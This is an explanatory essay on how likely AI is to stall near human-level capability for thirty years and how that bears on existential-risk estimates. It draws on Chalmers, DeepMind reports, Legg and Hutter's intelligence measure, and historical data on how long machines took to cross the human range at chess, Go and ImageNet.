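# Will AI stop near human level? The probability of a plateau and its effect on estimates of existential risk

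## What it means for AI to stop at human level

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, such as proving a theorem or planning a journey. Most AI systems of the last century did only one such task. Many researchers have long wanted to build a general system that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a person, and many of the largest AI organisations now hope to do so within a decade.

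Much of the hope and fear about such a system concerns what would come after it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself, and the successor could do the same. Writers on AI call this loop, in which AI speeds up the research behind better AI, recursive self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into three steps: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A human-level plateau occurs if the second step fails and machines stay at roughly human level.

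The probability that AI stops near human level affects estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Many arguments that AI poses such a risk assume machines far more capable than any person. A plateau would make that assumption false, but it would not remove the danger from human-level machines in very large numbers. Writers use "AI stops at human level" for several quite different events, so nobody can put a sensible probability on it until the phrase is defined.

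### Which humans

The lowest standard in common use is the ordinary adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. These standards are similar except on tasks that require schooling, where a system could match the median human but not a well-educated adult.

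A trained expert is a much higher standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024. A "competent" system on that scale performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "competent" level, which obscures the gap between the median adult and the median practitioner. The median adult cannot read an X-ray or translate Portuguese at all, whereas the median radiologist and the median translator can. People describe both standards as "median human level", but a machine stuck at the level of the median adult on every task would be of limited use to a hospital, while one that matched the median practitioner of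 every trade could take over a large share of the world's office work.

The next level is the best living individual, who marks the top of the human range. That range is the span of performance from an ordinary adult to the best living person at a given kind of task. Each kind of task has its own range, and hardly anyone is at the top of more than one. A system that matched the best mathematician at mathematics, the best trial lawyer at trials, and the best person at every other kind of task would therefore have a breadth no human has ever had, even if it never outperformed the best person at any of them. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level and no higher, across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions.

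Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for what they call ASI (artificial superintelligence). It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a big corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so on virtually all tasks of human interest. It should also be about ten times faster. The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Some such limit is necessary because better tools make people more capable, so a human standard would rise over time, and experts with unlimited technology could match any superintelligence by building one and using it. Chalmers deals with the same problem by fixing the baseline at current human standards and counting brains with implants as artificial.

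### Plateau, pause and ceiling

A human-level plateau means that the best AI systems reach the human range on most cognitive tasks and stay there for thirty years. This definition is specific enough to assign a probability to. The thirty-year threshold is a convention, but it fits the debate reasonably well because Chalmers allows "decades" for the step from human-level to more-than-human AI, and thirty years without that step would count heavily against his argument. Similar outcomes are easy to confuse with a plateau.

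| Outcome | What the best systems do | A human-level plateau? |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Reach the human range and stay in it for thirty years | Yes |
| Pause | Reach the range, stall for a few years, then pass the best individual | No |
| Ceiling | Reach the range and never leave it, because nothing can | Yes, and a permanent one |
| Slow growth | Keep improving, a little at a time | Only if they need more than thirty years to pass the best individual |
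| Early stop | Never reach the range | No |

A ceiling is a far stronger claim than a plateau. Chalmers mentions three reasons AI might stop at human level, and sees little initial plausibility in any of them. The first, that people are already as intelligent as any system could be, would make a ceiling. The other two are weaker. People may sit at a local maximum, a peak with no easy path to higher ones, or the human ability to create intelligence may happen to run out at the human level. Either would give a plateau that lasts until somebody finds a hard path or a better method. Five years without progress would fit a pause, a plateau and a ceiling equally well.

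Slow growth is the hardest row in the table to classify, and it is a realistic case. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying better hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), which gives about 11, and they round this down to ten, or one order of magnitude. They warn that each factor is uncertain. If every further step in capability needs exponentially more effective compute, even this growth produces only linear progress. Suppose that such progress takes AI from the median adult to the best individual over forty years. This meets the thirty-year test for a plateau, even though the systems never stop improving. Calling it a plateau is probably right for estimates of risk, where what matters is how long the world goes without machines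 above the human range, but wrong for a debate about barriers, since progress has not stopped and there is no barrier to explain. It helps to have a separate term, the stopping point, for the level at which capability stops rising for a long period, because a plateau in the thirty-year sense may not have one.

An early stop is no plateau, but it enters the arithmetic:

$$P(\text{plateau}) = P(\text{AI reaches the range}) \times P(\text{it stays there} \mid \text{it reaches the range})$$

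With made-up values of 80% and 10%, the product is 8%. A forecaster who expects current methods to fail early will also give a low number, for reasons unrelated to what happens at human level. Most of the interesting disagreement is about the conditional probability on the right. Estimates of it depend much on the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence.

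### Barriers and bans

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes two ways AI could stop advancing. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", or deliberate halt, humanity bans the research. Judging whether scientific barriers will stop AI requires evidence about the physics and economics of computing, while judging whether a ban will requires evidence about politics. The type of plateau also affects how long it is likely to last. A ban ends when a government repeals it or somebody breaks it, and by then the knowledge and hardware needed to go further may already exist.

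The probabilities in *AI Survival Stories*, however, do not apply directly to a human-level plateau, because the paper defines a plateau differently. In the paper, AI plateaus only if it does not become "extremely powerful", meaning able to threaten humanity's survival, within a few thousand years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could pose such a threat. If they are right, AI could stay within the human range for centuries without having plateaued in their sense.

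Chalmers includes disasters as a third kind of cause, besides technical limits and decisions to cap AI. He predicts more-than-human AI only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A worldwide ban that held for thirty years would therefore produce a human-level plateau without contradicting his argument. So would a nuclear war that wrecked the chip industry. Any list of causes needs a separate category for such a war, since nobody would have decided to cap AI and no law of nature or economics would have prevented further progress. Economic limits are harder to classify. If the next system would cost more than anyone is willing to pay, that belongs with the technical causes, though one could call it disinclination. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and that resource limits could fall on either side of it.

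### Copies, speed and uneven profiles

If AI stopped at the level of the median adult, it would still be possible to run a million copies of it. Genewein and colleagues agree that more instances do not make the individual model more intelligent, but they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. They also qualify their judgement that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, adding "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". How much more a group can do than its members depends on whether the work can be divided and how much effort it takes to coordinate them. A million median adults could transcribe every archive in Europe, but it is far from clear that any number of them could do the work of one good topologist. AI would therefore have plateaued at human level by the standard of an individual, but whether it would have done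 so by the standard of a large organisation is an open question. The copies would also keep getting cheaper, so their number could grow rapidly even if each one never improved. If the computing cost of a fixed workload falls by a factor of four each year, which Genewein and colleagues regard as conservative, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten.

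It is not always obvious what counts as one copy of an AI. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system as people deploy it, with its tools and built-in modules, and note that a modern system may call other AI systems. A product that consults a thousand instances of itself in the background is a single system to its user. The only clean solution is to state the unit, using one running instance with its ordinary tools for comparison with a person and the full collective for comparison with an organisation.

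Definitions differ in how they treat the speed of an expert-level system that works ten times faster than a person. Chalmers stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent, so on his definitions this system is not above human level. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want evaluators to measure it everywhere, noting that a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time. Genewein and colleagues include a tenfold speed-up in their definition of ASI. It is least confusing to judge the human range by the quality of the work when machine and person each take the time they need, and to report speed alongside it. By that measure the system is on a plateau, but it is still above the human range on any task with a deadline, and over thirty years each instance does three hundred years of expert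 work.

A million expert-level instances running at ten times human speed would do ten million expert-years of work in one calendar year. The DeepMind yardstick, fifty thousand experts working for ten years, comes to half a million expert-years. The instances would therefore do twenty times the work in a tenth of the time, though none of them is better than a good professional. This calculation doesn't show how well such a collective would perform, because coordination takes effort and more labour doesn't guarantee insight. But it does mean that "AI has plateaued at human level" and "superintelligence exists" could both be true in the same year, depending on whether one is judging individual instances or whole organisations.

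Current AI most closely fits the case of an uneven profile, in which a system is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things on arrival. Burnell and colleagues would chart this profile by giving a system a percentile within the human sample on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on social cognition would average about 92, which obscures its weakness. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes instead that a system holds a level only if it passes the threshold in every family of tasks. By that rule, the same system falls short of the human median despite its high scores on the other nine faculties.

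AI has plateaued at human level if it stays within the human range on most tasks, even if it is above that range on some and below it on others. A system could spend thirty years far above the range on half of tasks and below it on the other half, but it would not be human-level AI, even if its average fell in the middle. Calling that a human-level plateau would mislead people about the danger, because which tasks lie above the range matters more than how many. A lasting weakness at reading faces would do little to reduce the danger from a system that designed weapons, or new AI systems, better than any person can.

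### The objection that intelligence has no scale

Talk of levels assumes that a machine's capability can be compared with a person's. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) disputes this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many modes of cognition, each with its own continuum, so minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. He says that no scientist has a metric for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and that a squirrel that remembers where it left several thousand acorns beats every human at that task. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He also argues that no engineering design can optimise every dimension at once, so a do-everything mind will lose to specialised ones, and no single entity will do everything better than people do.

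The engineering argument is weaker than it looks, because trade-offs constrain designs with the same resources, and a machine can have more resources than a human brain. A system with vastly more computing power could outperform a person on every dimension, even if a specialised system of its own size outperformed it on each one. The objection that "above human level" is meaningless conflicts with Kelly's own question of why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, because a maximum also requires a scale. If "above human level" means nothing, then neither does "at human level", so the objection does not support a forecast of a plateau there.

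Chalmers discusses a more careful version of the objection. Psychologists widely hold that a general factor, *g*, correlates with many different abilities in people. An opponent can accept this and still doubt that the notion extends to machines, where abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate. The uneven abilities of AI systems suggest that the doubt is fair. Chalmers responds with an argument that doesn't depend on a notion of intelligence. It assumes that systems with more of some capacity, G, are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. It also assumes that people can build a system whose G exceeds their own, and that some capacity people care about, H, rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If these assumptions hold and nothing prevents it, G explodes and H rises with it. Chalmers acknowledges that whether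 any particular H does follow G is a substantive question, and the capacity to do science is a better candidate than the capacity to be happy.

A shorter reply appeals to speed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne borrow an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. We can compare the two without a scale of intelligence, because the fast being does whatever the person does, only sooner. Kelly's own list of minds superior to ours begins with one that is like a human mind but faster. The example is enough to show that "superhuman" is a coherent idea, but it shows little else, because a sceptic can accept faster minds and still doubt that there will be better ones.

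The most ambitious reply supplies a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which may be a program or a person, and μ is an environment, which is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. The formula covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The formula multiplies each expected reward by 2 to the power of minus K and adds up the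 results. Every extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

The weighting reflects Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that bets on simple patterns scores higher under the formula. In Legg and Hutter's examples, the IBM chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it collects almost all its reward in a single environment of small weight. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans perfectly on that basis.

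So a single ordering of all agents, with no reference to people, is possible, and "meaningless" was too strong a word. But the formula is close to useless for measuring a plateau. K is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from the formula. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the mathematics. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, rely on the measure for their continuum from AGI to ASI, but they mention the complaint that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in this one. The most serious problem for measuring a plateau is that nobody knows where people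 fall on the scale, so nobody knows what score would count as human level. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether the human score might be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms".

If there is no single usable scale of intelligence, we can still compare machines with people on particular tasks. We can also say that a system is above the human range if it outdoes the best living person at every task on a long list, however the tasks are weighted. But we have to give up claims about distance, such as "twice as intelligent" or Chalmers's comparison with a mouse. Chalmers himself notes that rescaling a measure, for instance by taking logarithms, can make his argument fail. We can still define a human-level plateau using a list of tasks. It means that on most of them, machines come to perform within the human range and then do not rise above it for thirty years. The tasks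 to watch most closely are those that behave like Chalmers's G, where a gain helps to produce the next gain. Programming and AI research are the obvious candidates. If machines leave the human range on those tasks while staying inside it on the rest, the plateau on the rest probably won't last.

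## The argument that the human range is a small target

The usual case against a human-level plateau is that human level is a small place for AI to stop. A lift that breaks down at a random height in a hundred-storey building probably won't break down between the fourth floor and the fifth. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The levels of capability that machines could reach span a wide scale.
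2. The human range covers a small part of it.
3. Nothing ties the stopping point of AI to that part.
4. So AI will probably stop somewhere else.

The step from the third line to the fourth needs an extra assumption, roughly that the stopping point is as likely to fall in one stretch of the scale as in any other of the same length. The probability of a plateau depends on this assumption as much as on the premises.

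### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did the most to make the second premise well known. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". He compared the differences that intelligence tests measure to millimetres of height among giants. His argument for this similarity was biological. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Selection would hardly favour a gene that is useful to so few, so complicated machinery spreads only when nearly everyone already has the parts it depends on. People therefore share the same mental machinery and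 differ only in small adjustments to it.

But the line in that sentence ends at humans. A small dot at the top of the range from amoeba to human shows how far evolution had come by the time it produced people, but it doesn't show how much room lies above them. The chapter also describes a map of all possible minds, with humanity in a tiny circle in one corner. That map does extend beyond us, but it shows kinds of mind rather than levels of ability, and many kinds could be about as capable as ours.

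Two years later, Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) extended the line to the right. He describes the everyday scale of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. He prefers a scale that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and continues beyond them. He argues that the gap between the idiot and Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that it is far smaller than the gap between the idiot and the chimpanzee. At the right-hand end he puts planet-sized computers from science fiction, though he admits that it is a fallacy to generalise from fiction. His better evidence for room above human intelligence is how badly the brain does some simple things. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration and trillions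 of firing synapses. Natural selection shaped the brain for hunting and arguing over food, and Yudkowsky finds it amazing that anyone did physics with it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. They may have had different measures in mind. If the measure is contributions to physics, Einstein is far ahead of the village idiot, who scores zero, as does the chimpanzee. Brain design puts the village idiot next to Einstein, but a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that measure the diagram should place the mouse not far from them either.

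Later retellings made the claim much broader. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents the difference between an average person and Einstein as trivial compared with the gap between mice and chimps "in any objective terms we choose". Its examples are evolutionary work, numbers of neurons, brain structure and performance on tasks. These four measures need not agree. Only performance on tasks bears directly on a plateau as defined above, and researchers can measure it without a theory of brains.

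Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion without discussing the width of the human range. He calls a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming is extendible, since almost every program has room for improvement, and he expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible too. Whoever reaches human level by such a method can then take it further. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit, or come close to, an upper bound on intelligence. This supports the third premise, because a limit at our level would be an odd coincidence on his view, though he doesn't estimate its probability.

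In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to place humans near the bottom of a longer scale of intelligence. He writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first. This makes sense if evolution is slow compared with history, because the first species able to start a civilisation will then build cities and laboratories long before selection can make it much more intelligent. The idea supports the small-target argument because it explains the human level without assuming a limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show how far above that level a mind could go.

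Bostrom also repeats Yudkowsky's comparison, and uses it to predict how fast AI will move. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) accepts that the idiot and Einstein are close together compared with man and mouse. But he denies that AI must therefore take much longer to get from mouse to average man than from average man to Einstein. He argues that we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone has, because there are so few Einsteins to study.

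*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes a related objection by comparing a rocket car slowed to a crawl by a broken fuel tank with the first car that could go two miles an hour. The rocket car needs an afternoon of repairs to go fast, while the early car needs two centuries of engineering, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already gone into the rocket car. A severely impaired person is like the rocket car, but a robot with the same test scores may be like the early car, so the small physical difference between impaired and brilliant people doesn't show how much work the robot still needs. Similarly, the brain of someone who has just died is very like a living brain, but nobody concludes that turning a dead brain into a working mind would take little work.

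I find no way around this for the second premise as Yudkowsky first defended it.

The argument requires the human range to be narrow when measured in the units of AI progress, such as effective compute. The similarity of human brains does not show that it is, so testing the claim requires evidence about machines.

### An even spread

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AI could stop anywhere along 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and that the human range is a band somewhere in the middle. The probability that AI stops within the human range is then 1/12, or about 8%, if the band is one order of magnitude wide, and 3/12, or 25%, if it is three orders wide.

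Those odds apply at the outset, when AI might still stop short of the human range. Once AI has reached the lower edge of the band, all the earlier stopping points are ruled out. If 8 of the 12 orders of magnitude remain, the probability of stopping in the band is 1/8, or 12.5%, for the narrow band and 3/8, or 37.5%, for the wide one. These are values for the conditional probability in the earlier formula. They agree with the initial odds, because the chance of reaching the band was 8/12, and 8/12 of 12.5% is again about 8%.

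So even on its own assumptions, the argument can leave a plateau fairly likely. Much depends on how much room there is above the band, which the first premise supplies. The wide band would get 15% if 20 orders of magnitude remained above its lower edge, and 50% if 6 did. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a popular essay, is optimistic about the room above the band and treats the human level as an accident of slow neurons and narrow birth canals. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, about a four-millionth of the speed possible in a machine, and a machine can be the size of a building. Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal measure of intelligence, is more cautious. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reports that Hutter is sure there is plenty of room for improvement overall, but isn't sure that a mind could be much more intelligent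 than a human, as opposed to faster.

The assumption of an even spread comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. A well-known problem with the rule is that its results depend on which quantity is assumed to be evenly spread. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to two centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have edges shorter than one centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a one-centimetre cube has an eighth of the volume of a two-centimetre cube. We have no reason to choose length over volume.

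The same thing happens with AI. Take the wide band again, with 8 orders of magnitude remaining, and spread the stopping point evenly over different quantities:

| Quantity over which the spread is even | Chance of stopping in the band |
|---|---|
| Effective compute itself | About 0.001% |
| Orders of magnitude of effective compute | 37.5% |
| A capability score that gains half as much from each order as from the one before | 88% |

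In the first row, nearly all the probability lies in the last order of magnitude because nearly all the compute is there. In the third, most of the gain in score comes early, so most of the probability lies there too. All three rows describe the same machines and the same band, so whether the human range is a small target depends on the choice of scale, which people often make without noticing.

The middle row is the easiest to defend. Effective compute has been growing by a roughly constant factor each year, so an even spread over orders of magnitude is close to an even spread over years. But this defence relies on knowledge of how AI grows, so ignorance alone no longer justifies the spread. Oddly, the chance of stopping in the next order also rises with each order passed, merely because of where somebody chose to end the scale. On an even spread over 12 orders, that chance is one in twelve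 at the start, one in eight after four orders, and a certainty at the last.

### A yearly chance of stopping

A better model drops the end of the scale and works with time. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a stop that lasts at least thirty years, *w* the width of the human range in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and *g* the number of orders by which effective compute grows each year. AI needs *w/g* years to cross the range. If *h* is constant, the probability that it stops on the way is

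$$P = 1 - e^{-hw/g}$$

This version needs only a weaker first premise, that there is some room above the human range, but no particular amount. The third premise here means that *h* is no higher inside the range than outside it. If AI crosses the range quickly, the target is small even if the range is wide, because there are fewer years in which something can go wrong.

Genewein and colleagues put growth at about one order of magnitude a year, and their three factors show what would happen if some of the growth ended. Better algorithms and hardware alone would give a factor of 4.5 a year, or 0.65 orders, and hardware alone would give 0.18. With an invented *h* of 5% and a range three orders wide, the results are:

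| Growth in orders per year | Years to cross the range | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all three factors, rounded) | 3 | 14% |
| 0.65 (investment stops growing) | 4.6 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.18 (hardware alone) | 17 | 57% |

Below a tenth of an order a year, the crossing takes more than thirty years, which already counts as a plateau.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human level rests on growth assumptions that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to support. If he is right, the small-target argument survives, because steady progress is enough to carry AI past the human range, but a lower *g* leaves more time for progress to stop first. The table probably understates this effect, since whatever slows growth may also make a full stop more likely. For example, investors who lose confidence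 might first stop raising their spending and then end it. With *g* at 0.3 and *h* doubled to 10%, the chance of a stop is 63%.

Reaching the human range should also change our estimate of *h*. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two views, one in which each order of magnitude carries a 5% chance of a lasting stop and one in which it carries a 25% chance. The forecaster's chance of a stop within the next three orders is then 36%. Now AI gets through four orders without stopping. The probability of this was 81% on the first view and 32% on the second, so the forecaster should raise the probability of the first view from 50% to 72%, and the chance of a stop within the next three orders falls to 26%. On an even spread over 12 orders, the same progress raised that chance from 25% to 37.5%. The estimates move in opposite directions because, under the even spread, progress only uses up the room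 in which a stop could occur, while the forecaster also learns from it that progress is hard to stop.

That lesson applies only if the conditions for future progress resemble those of past progress. If something helps AI reach human level and then stops helping, steady progress up to that point is poor evidence about what comes next.

### Martian designers

The third premise is often stated as "there is no reason to expect AI to stop at exactly human level." A participant in one online discussion replied that this isn't quite right, because human-level intelligences are developing the AI. If Martians built AI, their progress might slow as their machines approached the Martian level, though that level would mean nothing to anyone else. The same could happen to humans, or to an AI working on its own successor. The participant wasn't convinced that this would happen, and offered it only as a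 reason why human level is not a completely arbitrary place for progress to slow.

The same participant gave a probability of less than 20% that the best AI stays roughly comparable to humans for at least fifty years. The definition of "roughly comparable" was broad, covering any AI that can solve every problem that all people with an IQ of 80 or more can solve, leaving aside human relationships, as long as it isn't better than every human at every task. The participant still thought this level much more likely than any other place on the scale, which contradicts the third premise.

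Chalmers describes a mechanism that would have this effect, though he doesn't apply it to Martians. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion of intelligence. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If this halving continued, the total gain would approach a limit of about 21%. The final level depends on the starting point, so AI designed by Martians would level off about 21% above the Martian level, and AI designed by humans about 21% above ours. That is a little above the human range if the designers are the best researchers alive, and may be within it if they are ordinary engineers. Chalmers expects the gains to grow, and points to the large difference between what Turing designed and what an average person designs.

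There are good reasons to doubt that AI progress will slow near human level. People have built many things that far exceed anything in the living world, and a commenter on the economics site Econlib lists nuclear weapons, interplanetary spacecraft and radar as examples. The commenter argues that AI research that reaches human level only has to continue a little further to pass it, with cheaper and faster AI labour to help. The commenter adds that human intelligence varies with brain size, so a system with ten times as many neurons would be well past anything yet observed in people. This argument assumes that the trend holds beyond the observed range. The argument about labour is stronger, because a slowdown near human level would have to persist while the number of researchers rose enormously.

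The designers' own intelligence could easily be the limit if they must understand each improvement before they can make it. They need to understand much less if they can train a larger system and see whether it does better, so a Martian who cannot play chess well can still build a machine that learns to.

Chalmers gives a clearer case of a link to the human level. One route to human-level AI is brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain. A perfect emulation of an average person would think like an average person, so beyond a certain point, better emulation wouldn't yield a better mind. AI that arrived this way would land in the human range. Chalmers doubts that it would stay there, since researchers could modify the emulated brains, and emulations running on fast hardware could help to find an extendible method. Systems that learn from human writing might be tied to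 the human level in a similar way.

Human fear could also cause AI progress to stop near the human level. People may tolerate machines that are worse than humans at most things but become alarmed when machines catch up. A ban prompted by that alarm would come when AI was near the human level. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles like this one are the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

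In the yearly model, any such link raises *h* inside the human range. Suppose it raises *h* from 5% to 20% while growth stays at one order of magnitude a year. If the range is three orders wide, the chance of a stop within it rises from 14% to 45%, and someone who thinks the link is as likely as not to exist should put the chance at about 30%. If the range is one order wide, the chance rises from 5% to 18%, and the estimate at even odds is between 11% and 12%.

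## How wide the human range is and how fast AI crosses it

Machines have overtaken the best human players at chess and Go and matched trained people on a few tests of perception. These cases show how long machines took to cross the human range on a given task, and whether they slowed down on the way. AI Impacts compiled the dates below, mostly in 2020. Each duration starts when a program first did about as well as a human beginner, unless the table gives another starting point.

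| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006, rating above any human's | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994, about level with the world champion | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017, win over the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018, win over a strong professional | About 20 |
| Diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below eye doctors | 2016, level with eye doctors | 20 |
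| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

Chess has the best record because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player with rating $R_A$ who meets one with rating $R_B$ can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at about 800 in 1957, and a program called Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov nine years before that, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. The starting figure is shaky, since it comes from a diagram whose source AI Impacts could not find.

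The dates for the other games are less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so Chinook took the title without winning a game of the match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats this as the end of the range. Korzekwa's (2020) StarCraft estimate ends with a win over a professional who had come about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit, near the top of the human range but not above it. The winning program also played a later edition of the game than the early bots did, and how it compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than human hands can.

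The human standards are weaker still for ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at the category of each photograph in a large collection. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained standard on five people, who had no time limit and a median score of 81%, which is an error rate of 19%. Its trained standard is one annotator who practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1% wrong. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015.

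### Why chess took decades and ImageNet three years

The counts cover different stretches of human ability. Some people study chess from childhood and make a career of it, which pushes the top of the range far above the ordinary player. Nobody spends twenty years learning to sort photographs, so the best human score on ImageNet is probably well short of what a dedicated person could do. The count for eye disease leaves out the bottom of the range. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, against averages of 82% and 95% for ophthalmologists. It started just below the experts, at a task that an ordinary adult cannot do at all. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) puts even this last step at about ten years, though the dates it gives are twenty years apart.

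IBM's Watson similarly needed two or three years to get from the level of a weak champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best one in 2011. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* guesses that the whole range, from a beginner upwards, would have taken at least a decade. The same page also gives one roboticist's estimate that twenty years of work on grasping objects had covered less than 1% of the remaining distance to human level.

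In chess, the climb from average player to champion may have taken at least five to eight orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly list, which begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, slightly better than an average player. That machine had a 4 MHz processor, and the program that passed human level on the list in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz. Clock speed rose 300-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, and computing power rose by more than that because newer chips also do more work per tick. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of the progress in ratings to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, based on matches between versions of the chess program Stockfish. The estimate of five to eight orders of magnitude assumes that this split also held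 before 2005, which is a guess.

That climb took 21 years, an average of 0.25 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI as a whole now gains about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the same climb would take five to eight years.

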